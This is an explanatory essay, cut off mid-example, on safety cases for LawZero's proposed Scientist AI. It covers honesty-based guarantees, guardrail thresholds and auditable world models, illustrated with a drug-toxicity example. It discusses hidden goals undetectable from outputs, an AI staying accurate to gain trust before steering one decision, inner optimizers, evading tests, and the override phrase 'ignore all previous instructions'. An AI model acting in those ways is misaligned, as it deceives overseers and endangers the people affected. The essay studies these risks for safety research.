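# Whether partial inspection can support the safety case for an AI that produces scientific theories

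## The system, the two safety cases and what partial inspection means

Scientist AI is a proposed kind of artificial intelligence that would explain data and estimate how likely statements are to be true, without pursuing goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, leads the work on it at LawZero, a nonprofit he launched in 2025. He and his colleagues hope it will speed up research in fields such as medicine and act as a check on other AI systems by estimating the harm their actions would do. Nobody has built it yet. LawZero (2026) still described the system as under development when Canada and Germany announced up to CAD $300 million for the work in September 2026. So far it consists of a design, some mathematics and a set of arguments for why the finished system would be safe.

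One difficulty is that a system explaining large parts of the world may produce theories far too long for anyone to take in. People who want to rely on the system would then have to judge it from samples, its answers to questions and short accounts of its reasoning. Whether such evidence can support a claim of safety depends a good deal on how the system works.

### From written theories to a queryable Predictor

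*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides the Scientist AI into two parts. The first is a world model, which takes in observations and generates theories, which are sets of statements in ordinary or formal language about what causes what. It weights each theory T in proportion to T's prior probability multiplied by the probability T gives to the observed data, rather than settling on one theory. These weights form the Bayesian posterior over theories. The prior falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write the theory down, so if two theories fit the data equally well and one is ten bits shorter, the shorter one gets about a thousand times the weight.

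The second part, the inference machine, answers questions. Given a question X, a possible answer Y and the data D, it should return

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(T | D) · P(Y | X, T), summed over all theories T.

The system's answer is the average of the theories' predictions, weighted by each theory's posterior probability. If two equally weighted theories put the chance that a drug damages the liver at 40% and 2%, the answer is 21%. A system that picked only one theory might report 2% and miss the danger.

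Nobody can compute that sum, because there are too many theories to list. Bengio and his co-authors proposed training a neural network to approximate the result, largely on artificial examples generated from the world model. They compared this to Go, whose rules fit on a page of code, while playing it well takes a large network. Likewise, they expected the theories to tend to be readable, because the prior favours compact ones built from simple causal links, much as human science does. They expected many of the network's answers to be unreadable, just as a physicist may know the equations for flowing water and still be unable to put into words her quick guess about where it will go. They acknowledged that researchers had tried these training methods only on narrow theories with short descriptions.

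An inspector of the 2025 system would at least have had documents to read, but that became less certain in 2026. In March, *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) described an "estimator" of probabilities and a "generator" of hypotheses. It placed the causal model inside the estimator, where the model stays implicit until the generator extracts parts of it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) then formalised these parts and renamed them the Predictor and the Explainer. The Predictor takes a statement, with some context, and returns the probability that the statement is true. The Explainer proposes unobserved statements that would account for the data or support an answer. A scaffold of ordinary program code surrounds both and controls what the system releases to the user.

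LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes the Predictor as an interactive, "queryable" network of theories. For example, a user enters the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the Predictor returns 0.05. The mathematics still involves causal theories, since the Predictor should match a posterior over causal models. But the 2026 design has so many variables that, according to Bengio and colleagues, such a model "cannot be an explicit list" of equations. They treat it as a program that produces the equation for any variable on request. Training produces the Predictor, which returns probabilities and contains no such program in readable form, so a complete written theory may never exist.

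An auditor can still inspect the answers, the statements that the Explainer samples on the way to an answer, and the training process. The auditor could read the code to see whether anything in it rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers, and could look through the data, in which each record should be marked as either a direct observation or a claim that somebody made. The auditor could also inspect the scaffold, whose criteria for releasing an answer Bengio and colleagues require to be explicit and audited. Anyone with access can print the network's weights, but these are numbers, not statements. Much of this is still only planned. For the step that sorts observations from claims, the 2026 paper lists requirements but gives no finished algorithm.

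### What a safety case is, and the two on offer

Engineers in hazardous industries use a safety case to justify relying on a system. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The engineers state in the claim what is safe, where, and to what degree. The evidence consists of tests, measurements and records. It always concerns a limited number of past occasions, so the engineers use the argument to explain why it supports a claim about future ones.

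Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, uses the railway locomotive as an example. The claim might be that a locomotive poses an acceptably low risk to people who live beside the line. The argument is that it runs on rails and very rarely leaves them, so nobody has to work out what it would do in streets, fields or on beaches. Derailment records and inspections of wheels and track would supply the evidence. Without the argument, the evidence is only a list of journeys that went well. Worden infers that no device can have a valid safety case unless its makers have a theory of it that is simple enough to reason with. That is stricter than actual practice, since regulators approve some medicines on trial results while the mechanism is still unknown. But he is right that applying test results beyond the tests needs some justification.

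For an AI that produces scientific theories, there are two main candidates for that something.

In its honesty-based case, LawZero claims that a Predictor that has no goals and reports calibrated probabilities (about 70% of the statements it rates at 70% are true) will not steer people towards harm, whether or not anyone reads its theories. The support comes mainly from how the Predictor is trained, and includes a theorem that bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous one. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents this as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not as an absolute guarantee.

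The model-based case belongs to guaranteed safe AI, a research programme that David Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024. It rests on a world model that predicts the effects of an AI system's actions, a specification of what the system must not cause, and a verifier. The verifier either proves that the system meets the specification within the model or puts a bound on the probability that it does. People or machines must be able to audit the world model, because a proof about a wrong model gives no protection in the real world.

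### When a theory is too large to survey

Mathematicians faced a version of the size problem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions with a common border share a colour. Appel and Haken showed that a smallest map needing a fifth colour would have to contain at least one of nearly two thousand arrangements of regions. They then used a computer to check, over about 1,200 hours, that no map containing one of these arrangements could be a smallest map needing a fifth colour. No mathematician has worked through the computer's part of the proof by hand.

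In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that an ordinary proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can check it from beginning to end. He argued that the Appel–Haken proof is not surveyable, so anyone who accepts it relies on something closer to an experiment, namely that the program does what its programmers intended and that the machine ran it correctly. He illustrated this with a story about Martian mathematicians, the greatest of whom, Simon, begins to announce results by saying that he has verified them himself and that the proof is too long to write out. In time his colleagues accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko held that an appeal to a computer has the same form, although the grounds for relying on a computer can differ from the grounds for relying on Simon.

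Those grounds have since improved for the four-colour theorem. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the proof that a general-purpose proof-checking program could verify. The proof is no more surveyable than before, but people now have to trust only a small and much-used piece of software. This was possible because the proof applies the same procedure to each arrangement, so a short argument about the procedure covers them all.

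Worden describes a program at the other extreme, which multiplies whole numbers by looking up each answer in an enormous table of unknown origin. The only theory of this program is the table itself. No short argument covers its entries, and Worden concludes that a passed test shows only that the program passes that test. This is correct about a single bad entry that no test hit, but too strong for tests drawn at random, which give some evidence about the table as a whole. A machine-made scientific theory could fall anywhere between these extremes. It resembles the four-colour proof if a few general laws generate all the rest, and is more like the table if it is a patchwork of local regularities.

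In *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale*, Jansen, Clark and colleagues (2026) used AI to synthesise 2,900 theories from 13,700 research papers. A determined team could still read all the theories. For a harder case, suppose a machine has produced a theory of drug toxicity with ten million statements, and a drug company consults it before releasing compounds for trials in people. One statement might describe how a certain group of atoms reacts with a liver enzyme, and another might give the dose at which that reaction starts to kill cells.

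At a minute per statement, reading the theory's ten million statements would take one person a little over 80 working years, so a hundred readers could finish within a year. A large company could pay for that. But each reader would then know only one per cent of the theory, and toxicity often arises from combinations, as when one drug blocks the enzyme that clears another from the body. The statements form about fifty trillion pairs, so the theory can't be surveyed in Tymoczko's sense even though people could read all of it.

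In the 2025 design, the ten million statements in the example could be stored in a file. In the 2026 design, they are the statements about toxicity that the Predictor would give a high probability if asked, and nobody has a list of them.

### Partial inspection, and what it might show

Partial inspection means any check that looks at less than the whole theory. The company in the example has a choice of methods.

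It could run a spot-check, which compares a sample with an independent standard. Its toxicologists might draw 500 of the ten million statements at random and test each against published experiments or new laboratory work. They could also sample answers by asking about 500 older compounds whose trial results are on record.

Or the company could rely on queries, where an inspector chooses a question and checks the answer against known facts or the system's other answers. She might ask for the probability that a compound damages the liver, then for the probability that it does not, and check whether the two add up to one. She might also repeat the question using another chemical name for the compound and see whether the probability changes.

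A summary is a shorter account of the theory, or of the reasons for one answer, written for human readers. For a compound with a high predicted risk, a two-page summary might explain that the liver turns the drug into a reactive product that binds to liver proteins. In the 2025 design, Bengio and colleagues expected explanations to take this form, with a person or another AI able to ask for more detail on any step.

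The company may use such checks to find out whether the theory is true, whether the system honestly reports what it believes, or whether the system has goals. A good result on one of these questions does not settle the others.

The theory is true if compounds act in the body as its statements describe. Whether the system reports honestly depends instead on how its output relates to its evidence. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest when its answers depend only on the prior, the kinds of model under consideration and the data, and not at all on the answers' consequences. They add that honesty in this sense "allows for fallibility". If the company's data include very few pregnant women, an honest system can rate as safe a compound that harms the foetus.

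"What the system believes" can also mean, more literally, whatever the network's internal computations represent, which may differ from the first meaning. The 2026 paper acknowledges that a network could contain representations that are never expressed as statements. According to the published summary of *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio's talk on the same programme, he promises only that such a system will not lie, and it may still withhold knowledge. A drug company would care about withheld knowledge as well as lies.

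The absence of goals is the hardest of the three to see from outside. Even if all 500 sampled statements turn out to be correct, the system could still have a goal. A system that aimed to get one compound released would have every reason to be correct about almost everything else, so that the company would come to rely on it. Bengio and colleagues themselves warn that goal-directed behaviour "may not even be detectable through the system's stated outputs". Conversely, a system with no goals could be wrong about half of chemistry.

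The two safety cases rely on these findings to different degrees. The honesty-based case requires the system to report honestly and have no goals. The system can be ignorant of a good deal, as long as its probabilities reflect that ignorance. The model-based case mainly requires the world model to be true, at least in the parts that bear on the harm in question. In principle, a correct model could come from a source with goals of its own. Five hundred correct statements about toxicity are therefore direct evidence for a model-based case, but much less direct evidence for an honesty-based one.

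## The case from disinterest and honest calibration

Developers train today's AI assistants first to imitate human writing and then to give answers that people approve of. LawZero argues that either step can give a system unwanted goals, because human writing is full of people pursuing goals and because flattery and deception can both win approval. Bengio and colleagues call the result implicit agency. They propose a training method that never rewards it, rather than planning to find it by inspecting the finished system, and then argue that it is very unlikely to appear by accident.

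They describe the resulting Predictor as disinterested, meaning that it has no stake in what follows from its answers. Bengio compares it to the laws of physics, which yield predictions without favouring any outcome. Fornasiere and colleagues divide agency into affordances (the means to act), goal-directedness and intelligence, and want to limit the first two while increasing the third. To do this, the 2026 design relies on how developers prepare the data, what they train the Predictor to match, what they never reward, and a check on each answer before release.

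### Facts and reports of what people said

A program would first sort every piece of training data into factual observations and communication acts, a step that LawZero calls contextualization. A factual observation records a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named source said something, along with where and when. Anything that does not clearly qualify as a fact becomes a communication act. Bengio and colleagues give the example of the Flat Earth Society, whose website claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The dataset would correctly record that the society said this in 2025 and leave open whether the claim is true.

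In the drug company's case, an enzyme level measured in a patient's blood would be a fact, while a manufacturer's statement that its compound does not harm the liver would be a communication act. The Predictor would have to estimate from the rest of the data how likely the statement is to be true. During training, the candidate explanations for why somebody made a claim must always include that the claim is true. If forty researchers in six countries report that a compound damages the liver, the shortest explanation is usually that it does. The prior penalises length, so it favours that single explanation over forty separate ones.

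The sorting matters for safety because a system trained to continue human text learns to write as people do, including people who are lying or scheming. A Predictor trained on sorted data has to explain such text and is not rewarded for producing more of it. LawZero cites a finding by the AI company Anthropic that training on text about undesirable behaviour makes a system more likely to behave that way. Sorting should also partly protect against hostile inputs. If a document contains an order to ignore all previous instructions, the Predictor receives only the fact that somebody wrote those words. Developers cannot simply adapt an existing language model and claim the paper's guarantees for it, because that model learned from unsorted text.

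Somebody still has to decide what counts as a fact. LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement, whereas the 2026 paper treats published scientific theories as claims made by their authors. If the program files a false statement as a fact, no amount of other evidence can outweigh it, because the Predictor treats factual records as certain. Bengio and colleagues expect such mistakes to be rare, and propose handling them with data-quality checks and more cautious answers.

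### One target for training

Developers then train the Predictor only to match the Bayesian posterior. They minimise a loss, a number that measures how far the Predictor's answers are from the posterior's. The loss must be zero if every answer matches and above zero otherwise.

A small calculation shows why the authors regard the posterior as honest. Suppose the prior gives a compound a 10% chance of damaging the liver. The company then finds raised liver enzymes in a test animal, which happens 60% of the time with a harmful compound and 10% of the time with a harmless one. The posterior probability of harm is

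(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.06 / 0.15 = 40%.

The company may lose a billion dollars if the answer comes out above 30%, but nothing in the calculation represents that loss.

A real Predictor will only approximate the posterior, so it also matters how the approximation fails. Bengio and colleagues are most concerned about confident errors. They call a Predictor epistemically cautious if it rarely gives a near-certain answer where the posterior is less certain. With their tolerance set at 10%, the Predictor fails on a question if it gives a probability above 95% where the posterior is below 90%, or below 5% where the posterior is above 10%. They prove that the share of users' questions on which the Predictor fails in this way shrinks towards zero as training continues.

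The proof is short because it assumes the hard part, that the Predictor's answers converge on the posterior's for those questions. It also concerns the share of questions, so it allows a badly overconfident answer to a question that hardly anyone asks, such as one a toxicologist might ask about an unusual class of compounds.

If the convergence does happen, the system gives the posterior's answers in the limit, so it is as safe as the posterior would be with the same check on its outputs. But every actual training run stops short of the limit, and an imperfect Predictor might have errors that work together towards some harm. The rest of the argument concerns how likely that is.

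### No reward for consequences

LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and wants to predict the result. He can make sure he is right by predicting a defeat and then losing on purpose. A system rewarded for accurate forecasts could similarly learn to make its forecasts come true if it had any influence over the events.

The remedy is consequence-invariance, which means that no part of training may favour one Predictor over another because of what its answers would bring about. This applies to the loss, the update rule, and the choice between checkpoints, which are versions of the network saved during training. Suppose that LawZero released two checkpoints for a year and kept the one whose forecasts came true more often. A checkpoint would do well if it predicted that promising drugs would fail and so persuaded companies to abandon them. LawZero's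 developers must therefore choose checkpoints by how well they fit a fixed dataset. The developers can add what happened after release to the data for a later training run, where it counts as ordinary evidence.

The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers if someone asks. It learns to treat the release of an answer as an outside intervention, which can change the future but carries no information about the past. For example, releasing an estimate of a 40% risk of liver damage may make the company more likely to drop the compound, but the release is not evidence about whether the compound is toxic. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, a critique that predates the 2026 paper, doubted that an AI could predict the world while unable to model itself. The newer design largely avoids this difficulty because the Predictor represents its released answers as variables like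 any others.

Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance mathematically. They consider every swap of possible futures that changes neither the past nor any prior probability. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if rewriting the questions to match any such swap leaves its answers unchanged. They prove that the posterior has this property.

In the paper's example, a point moves one step left or right along a number line, and the Predictor's released forecast partly determines the direction. Swapping left and right leaves the prior unchanged. To steer the point to +5 from everywhere, the Predictor would have to push it right at both +3 and −3. Consequence-invariance forbids this, because whatever push the Predictor gives at +3 must be reversed at −3. The Predictor could still steer the point to zero, because pushing left at +3 and right at −3 respects the symmetry. The protection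 therefore depends on how many symmetries of this kind the real world has, which the paper leaves open.

A partly trained Predictor will almost always break the symmetry somewhere through ordinary mistakes, so the formal requirement applies to the training process and its loss, not to every Predictor that training produces.

### Checking each answer before release

Before releasing an answer, the Scaffold (the ordinary program code around the Predictor) asks the Predictor two further questions. It asks how likely a named harm H would be if the system released the answer, and how likely H would be if the system released nothing. The Guardrail compares the two on the log-odds scale:

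rise in risk = logit Q(H | release the answer) − logit Q(H | release nothing), where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Q is the Predictor's probability, and a negative result counts as zero. If the rise reaches the designers' chosen threshold α, the system returns "noprediction" instead of the answer.

In LawZero's example, a user enters the statement that steps X, Y and Z will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor assigns the statement a probability of 55%, and assigns a 30% probability that telling the user this would lead to a harm on the designers' list. If the probability of harm without the answer were 1%, answering would raise the log-odds from about −4.6 to −0.8, an increase of roughly 3.7, and any sensible threshold would block the answer. Log-odds are also sensitive to changes in the risk of rare disasters. An increase from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand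 adds less than a thousandth of a percentage point to the probability, but raises the log-odds by 2.3.

This rule makes sense only where declining to predict is the safe choice. If a hospital asks whether an antidote will work on a dying patient, "noprediction" may be the more dangerous reply. Bengio and colleagues say such uses need a separate analysis.

Small risks can also add up. With a threshold of 0.1, the Guardrail would let through a hundred answers that each raise the log-odds by 0.09. If the increases add, the total is 9, which multiplies the odds of harm by about 8,000. The argument therefore needs an extra assumption, that the honest posterior with its Guardrail stays below an overall limit across the deployment. The paper suggests that designers might divide a fixed total of allowed risk among the answers, but leaves the details to later work.

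### The theorem

The Guardrail depends on the Predictor's own estimates of harm, so it fails if those estimates are too low. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if its answers, with the Guardrail switched on, would raise the log-odds of H over the whole deployment by more than the overall limit, compared with a system that never answers. They measure this rise using the honest posterior, so the definition leaves out any harm that the posterior would miss.

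Their main theorem bounds the probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The two factors are defined by sorting all possible Predictors into loss bands. Predictors in the same band are about equally far from the posterior overall, but they may make quite different mistakes.

R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any band before training, when the weights are random. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous fraction of a band. If at most one in a billion networks in a band is dangerous at the start, and training could raise that to at most one in a million, C_bad is 1,000 for that band. The theorem uses a single C_bad large enough for every band and every step of training.

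At any step of training, the network is in exactly one band. The probability that it is dangerous is therefore the sum, over all bands, of the probability that it is in a band times the fraction of networks in that band that are dangerous. That fraction is never more than C_bad × R_shell, and the probabilities of being in the bands add up to one, so the sum is at most C_bad × R_shell. In the example, the bound would be one in a million.

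As the paper acknowledges, the theorem is only algebra once one assumes that training enriches the dangerous group by a limited factor. It does not show that the factor is small. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were a billion, the bound would be one, which rules nothing out. So the case depends on the paper's reasons for expecting both R_shell and C_bad to be small.

For C_bad, the reason is consequence-invariance. Training responds to accuracy, coherence and technical features of the network such as its gradients, which indicate how to adjust the weights. None of these identifies a network as dangerous, so training could favour dangerous networks only if they happened to share some feature it responds to. The paper argues, but does not prove, that any such effect should depend on the number of errors the harm requires, not on the far larger number of questions the Predictor can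 answer.

For R_shell, the reason is that serious harm requires coordinated errors. The argument covers harms that require many understated risks, or a few very large ones. Of all the ways a Predictor can be wrong by a given amount, few have every error in the place and direction that such harm requires.

The appendix works this out for an idealised case in which errors point in random directions in a space with a very large number of dimensions. Suppose the space has a million dimensions and a harm depends on 100 of them. On average, those 100 hold one ten-thousandth of the total squared error. If the harm requires ten times that share, the paper's formula gives a probability below 10⁻³⁰⁰. Adding dimensions makes the probability smaller still, provided the harm depends on the same 100 and requires the same share of the error. In the idealised case, a system that answers more questions is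 therefore less likely to be dangerous by chance, although it is harder for a person to read.

Errors in real networks may not point in random directions. If harmful errors line up with changes that barely affect the loss, the figure "can collapse", according to the paper.

### A chatbot and ten thousand errors

The paper illustrates this with a mental-health chatbot. A Scientist AI Predictor acts as its Guardrail and accepts or rejects each reply. The harm H is serious psychological harm to many users who began healthy. Causing H would probably take a long series of replies, each leaving the user a little more vulnerable, and the Guardrail would have to accept nearly all of them.

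Suppose there are 100 users and 100 critical turns in each conversation. The Predictor then has to make 100 × 100 = 10,000 errors, all in the dangerous direction. If 1% of the Predictors in a loss band would make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that would make all of them is

(10⁻²)^10,000 = 10⁻²⁰,⁰⁰⁰.

Bengio and colleagues offer this only to give a sense of scale, and describe the 1% as illustrative. The assumption that the errors are independent is more doubtful, because all 10,000 judgements come from one network, which may repeat the same mistake. For example, it might treat a user's growing dependence on the chatbot as a sign that the conversations are helping. If each user's hundred errors either all occur or none do, only 100 independent events remain, and the fraction is 10⁻²⁰⁰. If a single misunderstanding produces all the errors for every user, the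 fraction is 1%.

The theorem still holds, because it does not assume that the errors are independent. R_shell is defined as the actual fraction of networks that show the whole dangerous pattern, however the errors are related. But the tiny number does not apply to R_shell. Showing that R_shell is small would require evidence that misunderstandings broad enough to cause the harm are rare among networks of similar loss, and the chatbot calculation provides none.

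The argument is also much weaker for harms that require only a few errors. The drug company could hurt many people by releasing one toxic compound after one wrong answer. Even with independence, the same 1% then gives a fraction of 1%. Here the company would have to rely on the Predictor's accuracy and its own trials. LawZero says the case does not cover one-off honest mistakes.

### What replaces the reader

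Nothing in the theorem or its proof requires anyone to read a theory. No reader has to decide which theories deserve belief, because the posterior weighs them against the data. Nor does anyone have to check that the system's answers follow from its theories, because the loss penalises any answer that departs from the posterior. The safety case also doesn't rely on searching the theories for signs of a hidden plan. It relies instead on the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare and that training does not steer towards them. The argument is therefore the same whether the toxicity theory has ten statements or ten million.

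People must still trust a number of other things, most of which they can inspect.

| What people must trust | What has to be true of it |
|---|---|
| Training code | Neither the loss nor the update rule rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers |
| Data preparation | The program sorts facts from claims correctly, and nobody has chosen the data or the prior to push answers towards a harm |
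| Checkpoint selection | Developers compare versions on fixed data, never on what happened after release |
| Scaffold rules | The code applies explicit, audited criteria when it withholds an answer or chooses between candidates |
| Harm settings | The designers have named the right harms and set the thresholds low enough |

The Scaffold's rules matter because some forecasts make themselves true. If the system gives a bank a 5% chance of collapse, depositors stay calm and the forecast is accurate, but a 90% forecast would also be accurate because depositors would withdraw their money. The Predictor has no grounds for choosing between the two, so the Scaffold must choose, and its choice affects whether the bank survives. Bengio and colleagues allow it to prefer the answer with less predicted harm, which is a goal, but one that an auditor can find in the code.

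These items are probably much smaller than a theory with ten million statements, and people wrote most of them. A team of engineers could read all of the training code. The dataset, however, would be far larger than the theory, so an auditor could check only samples of it and the program that sorts it.

### Objections to the argument

According to the paper, neither C_bad nor R_shell is "directly computable in practice". The bands that matter most for R_shell contain accurate Predictors, and a network with random weights is almost never accurate, so it isn't practical to draw random networks until enough accurate ones turn up and then count the dangerous ones among them. Red-teamers could show that a claimed value of R_shell is too low by finding many dangerous networks in one band, but failing to find them would not show that the value is right. So the theorem does not currently give a number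 for the risk, though it does identify the two claims a critic has to dispute.

Another objection is that training might produce an inner optimizer, a goal-seeking process inside the network that nobody specified. It might give accurate answers nearly everywhere and understate harm only where this served its goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that the theorem does not depend on where the errors come from. To do serious damage, an inner optimizer would have to produce a coordinated pattern of understated risks, and any Predictor with that pattern already counts as dangerous. They add that the loss penalises these errors, and that the Predictor keeps no memory between questions, which rules out plans that require memory.

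The reply is sound as far as the theorem goes, but it makes a small R_shell harder to believe. An inner optimizer is a single cause that would make thousands of errors occur together. It would not need memory, because a fixed rule such as "understate the risk of this compound" works the same way every time. The training penalty may also be slight. The design requires questions about harm to carry at least some minimum share of the training weight. If that share is a tenth, spread evenly over a billion questions, ten thousand false answers would carry only a millionth of the total weight, and the Predictor could still have a very low loss unless the errors were extreme. The authors accept that localised errors of this kind can occur within a band, and again rely on their rarity.

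They also argue that an auditor might be able to detect an inner optimizer, because the Explainer has to state the reasons behind an answer and a hidden goal might appear among them. This is the only part of their reply that relies on inspection, and the auditor would read a sample of explanations, not the theory. They do not claim that this would always work. If the network never puts the goal into words, which is an instance of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, they rely on the theorem instead.

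Bengio and colleagues admit that testers could hardly certify consequence-invariance from a system's behaviour, because a Predictor trained with a forbidden reward might give the same answers as a permitted one on every question a tester tries. They hope instead to design the loss so that it has the property by construction. One proposal splits the loss into two parts. The first would train the Predictor's beliefs about the past and about how things work, and the second would train its forecasts from those beliefs without being able to alter them. They have not yet shown that this satisfies their formal definition, and how the definition relates to the plain rule against rewarding consequences is still partly open.

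Another limit of the plain rule is that it governs each training run but not people's choices about which runs to repeat. If LawZero trained several generations of Predictors and kept the methods that had produced the ones users liked, it would be selecting for consequences even though every run obeyed the rule. Code review would not reveal this, so an auditor would also have to examine the organisation's decisions.

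Outside criticism of the theorem itself is hard to find so far, perhaps because the theorem is so recent. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* discusses the 2025 papers, but one of its points still applies. The argument against hidden goals covers only the Predictor, and anyone can make the system goal-directed by building other software around it. Preventing that takes a commitment from the people in charge, which no theorem can supply. The 2026 theorem does include one piece of surrounding software, the Guardrail. But the 2026 paper accepts that a larger system may be an agent even if its Predictor is not, and it leaves the safety of such systems to future work.

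Experiments could settle some of these disputes. LawZero proposed tests of the paper's assumptions when it announced the paper, but reported no results. In one test, which bears directly on C_bad, researchers would take networks with similar losses, label those that behave dangerously on a stand-in task, and check whether gradients or other features that training responds to can distinguish them. If they can, training may be able to favour dangerous networks without anyone having rewarded danger. In another test, researchers would retrain an existing language model on sorted data and compare its reasoning and safety with those of ordinary models. That would be much cheaper than building a Predictor from scratch, but the retrained model would not meet the conditions of the paper's guarantee.

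## The case from an auditable world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for quantifying an AI system's risk before anyone deploys it. The theorem behind the honesty-based case does not yet do this, and it applies only to systems trained in a particular way, whereas the paper's method does not depend on how the system was trained. People do not have to understand the AI itself, but they do have to understand a model of the world in which it will act. Bengio is one of the paper's 17 authors.

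Part of their argument comes from the history of engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. They doubt that tests alone can do the same for AI. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. A more capable system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

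### What the guarantee consists of

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee produced by a world model, a safety specification and a verifier together. The specification should express how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. The world model has to cover every future effect of the system that is relevant to the specification. Where feasible, it should over-approximate those effects, allowing for more outcomes than can occur.

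In the formal version, the AI is a policy π, a rule that chooses each action based on everything the system has observed and done so far. The world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what might happen next. The specification ψ gives each pair of policy and model a value between 0 and 1, and the verifier calculates or bounds that value. The system qualifies if the verifier's result falls within a permitted range.

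In the drug company's case, the policy might be an AI that decides which compounds go into human trials and at what dose, and the world model would be the toxicity theory. The specification might require that a participant's chance of liver failure stay below one in 10,000, so ψ would be that chance as calculated from the theory. Without a world model, the verifier could prove only facts about the AI's inputs and outputs, for example that it never recommends more than 1,000 mg. Liver failure happens in a patient, so a proof about it needs a description of how patients respond to drugs.

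Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a readable model of an AI's surroundings might be easier to obtain than a readable AI, just as the rules of a game are simpler than a program that plays it well. This argument is good for an AI that controls a power station or a car, but weaker for one that produces scientific theories, because there the world model is itself enormous and nobody can read it.

### Six grades of world model

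Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from Level 0 to Level 5 by how much safety each kind would provide if successfully built.

| Level | World model, in the paper's wording | What an inspector would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are "implicit in the training data" and in the implementation | Work out the assumptions from the data and the code |
| 1 | "a trained black-box world simulator" | Compare its predictions with real outcomes, case by case |
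| 2 | "a machine-learned generative model of probabilistic causal models" | Check whether it gives enough credence to particular models that people have made |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models "fully audited by human domain experts" | Read the whole model and judge its causal claims |
| 4 | Models "formally verified as sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws" | Check the proof that connects the model to physics, and the measurements the model starts from |
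| 5 | None; specifications are "universally quantified over the entire set of all possible worlds" | Check the specification and the proof |

Human experts audit the model at Level 3. At Level 4 there is a proof that the model is sound, meaning it never rules out anything the underlying physics allows. Engineers can sometimes write a model at Level 4 or 5 by hand, as they have for aircraft controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that a machine will have to write or learn the model for anything as complicated as an economy or an ecosystem. A language model might write the world model as a program that people can read, and the program's level would then depend on how thoroughly they audited it.

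They put Bengio's approach at Level 2, or at Level 4 if the resulting model passes further checks. The Level 2 test is modest. For example, toxicologists might find that the system gives 30% credence to the published account of how a certain enzyme works. They would then know that the system hasn't overlooked that account, but nothing about the theories that share the other 70%.

Level 5 cannot be achieved for toxicity, because every compound is poisonous in some possible world. It suits narrower claims, such as that the company's software never releases a compound that isn't on an approved list. Level 4 would also leave some biology to check. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even a perfect model of physics would not establish whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on what human cells are like. Scientists have to infer this from observations, and someone with the right expertise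 has to judge the inference.

The drug company would therefore need experts at Level 3 for much of its theory. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a single system to mix levels, so the company could use a higher level for simpler equipment such as a dosing pump. But Level 3 requires experts to audit the model *fully*, and the company's theory has ten million statements whose effects depend on one another. Taken literally, the standard rules out partial inspection. To audit only the statements that a given proof uses, the company would first need to know that the theory had left nothing relevant out.

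### One missing pathway

The length of the proof is much less of a problem, because a small program can check it, as with the four-colour theorem. People still have to get the world model and the specification right. Nora Ammann similarly writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme on these methods, that when proofs are automated, the need for trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

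Suppose the company's AI proposes giving trial participants 1,000 mg of a new painkiller a day. According to the toxicity theory, one liver enzyme turns 5% of the drug into a reactive product, and the body gets rid of the rest harmlessly. The theory also holds that every participant's liver can neutralise 100 mg of the reactive product a day. The verifier calculates

1,000 mg × 5% = 50 mg,

which is half of what the liver can handle. Within the theory the dose never causes liver failure, so the verifier issues a certificate.

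Suppose that people have a second enzyme, missing from the theory, that turns another 10% of the drug into the same reactive product. The liver then has to deal with 150 mg a day, and participants become seriously ill. The company could recheck the proof with ten different programs, and all of them would accept it, because every step follows from the theory. The certificate established only that the dose was safe in a body with one such enzyme.

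Each statement about the first enzyme may be true. The mistake is assuming that no other enzyme matters, and the modellers may never have written that assumption down, so reading the theory line by line might not expose it. An auditor would need to know enough about livers to ask what else might act on the drug.

Similarly, Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified computer systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. A proof about software usually assumes that memory keeps whatever the program stores there. If an attacker physically disturbs the memory, the proof is still valid but no longer describes the machine. One response, which they take from earlier work by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, is to extend the proofs to cover sensors, memory and processors. That enlarges the model that needs auditing.

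### Models that allow more than reality does

A world model can leave things out and still support a valid guarantee if it is wrong in the safe direction. Suppose the modellers admit that they may not know every enzyme involved. Instead of fixing the share of the drug that becomes reactive at 5%, they let it be anything from 0% to 20%. The verifier must now show that a dose is safe for every share in that range. The original 1,000 mg fails, because 20% of it is 200 mg. A dose of 400 mg passes:

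400 mg × 20% = 80 mg.

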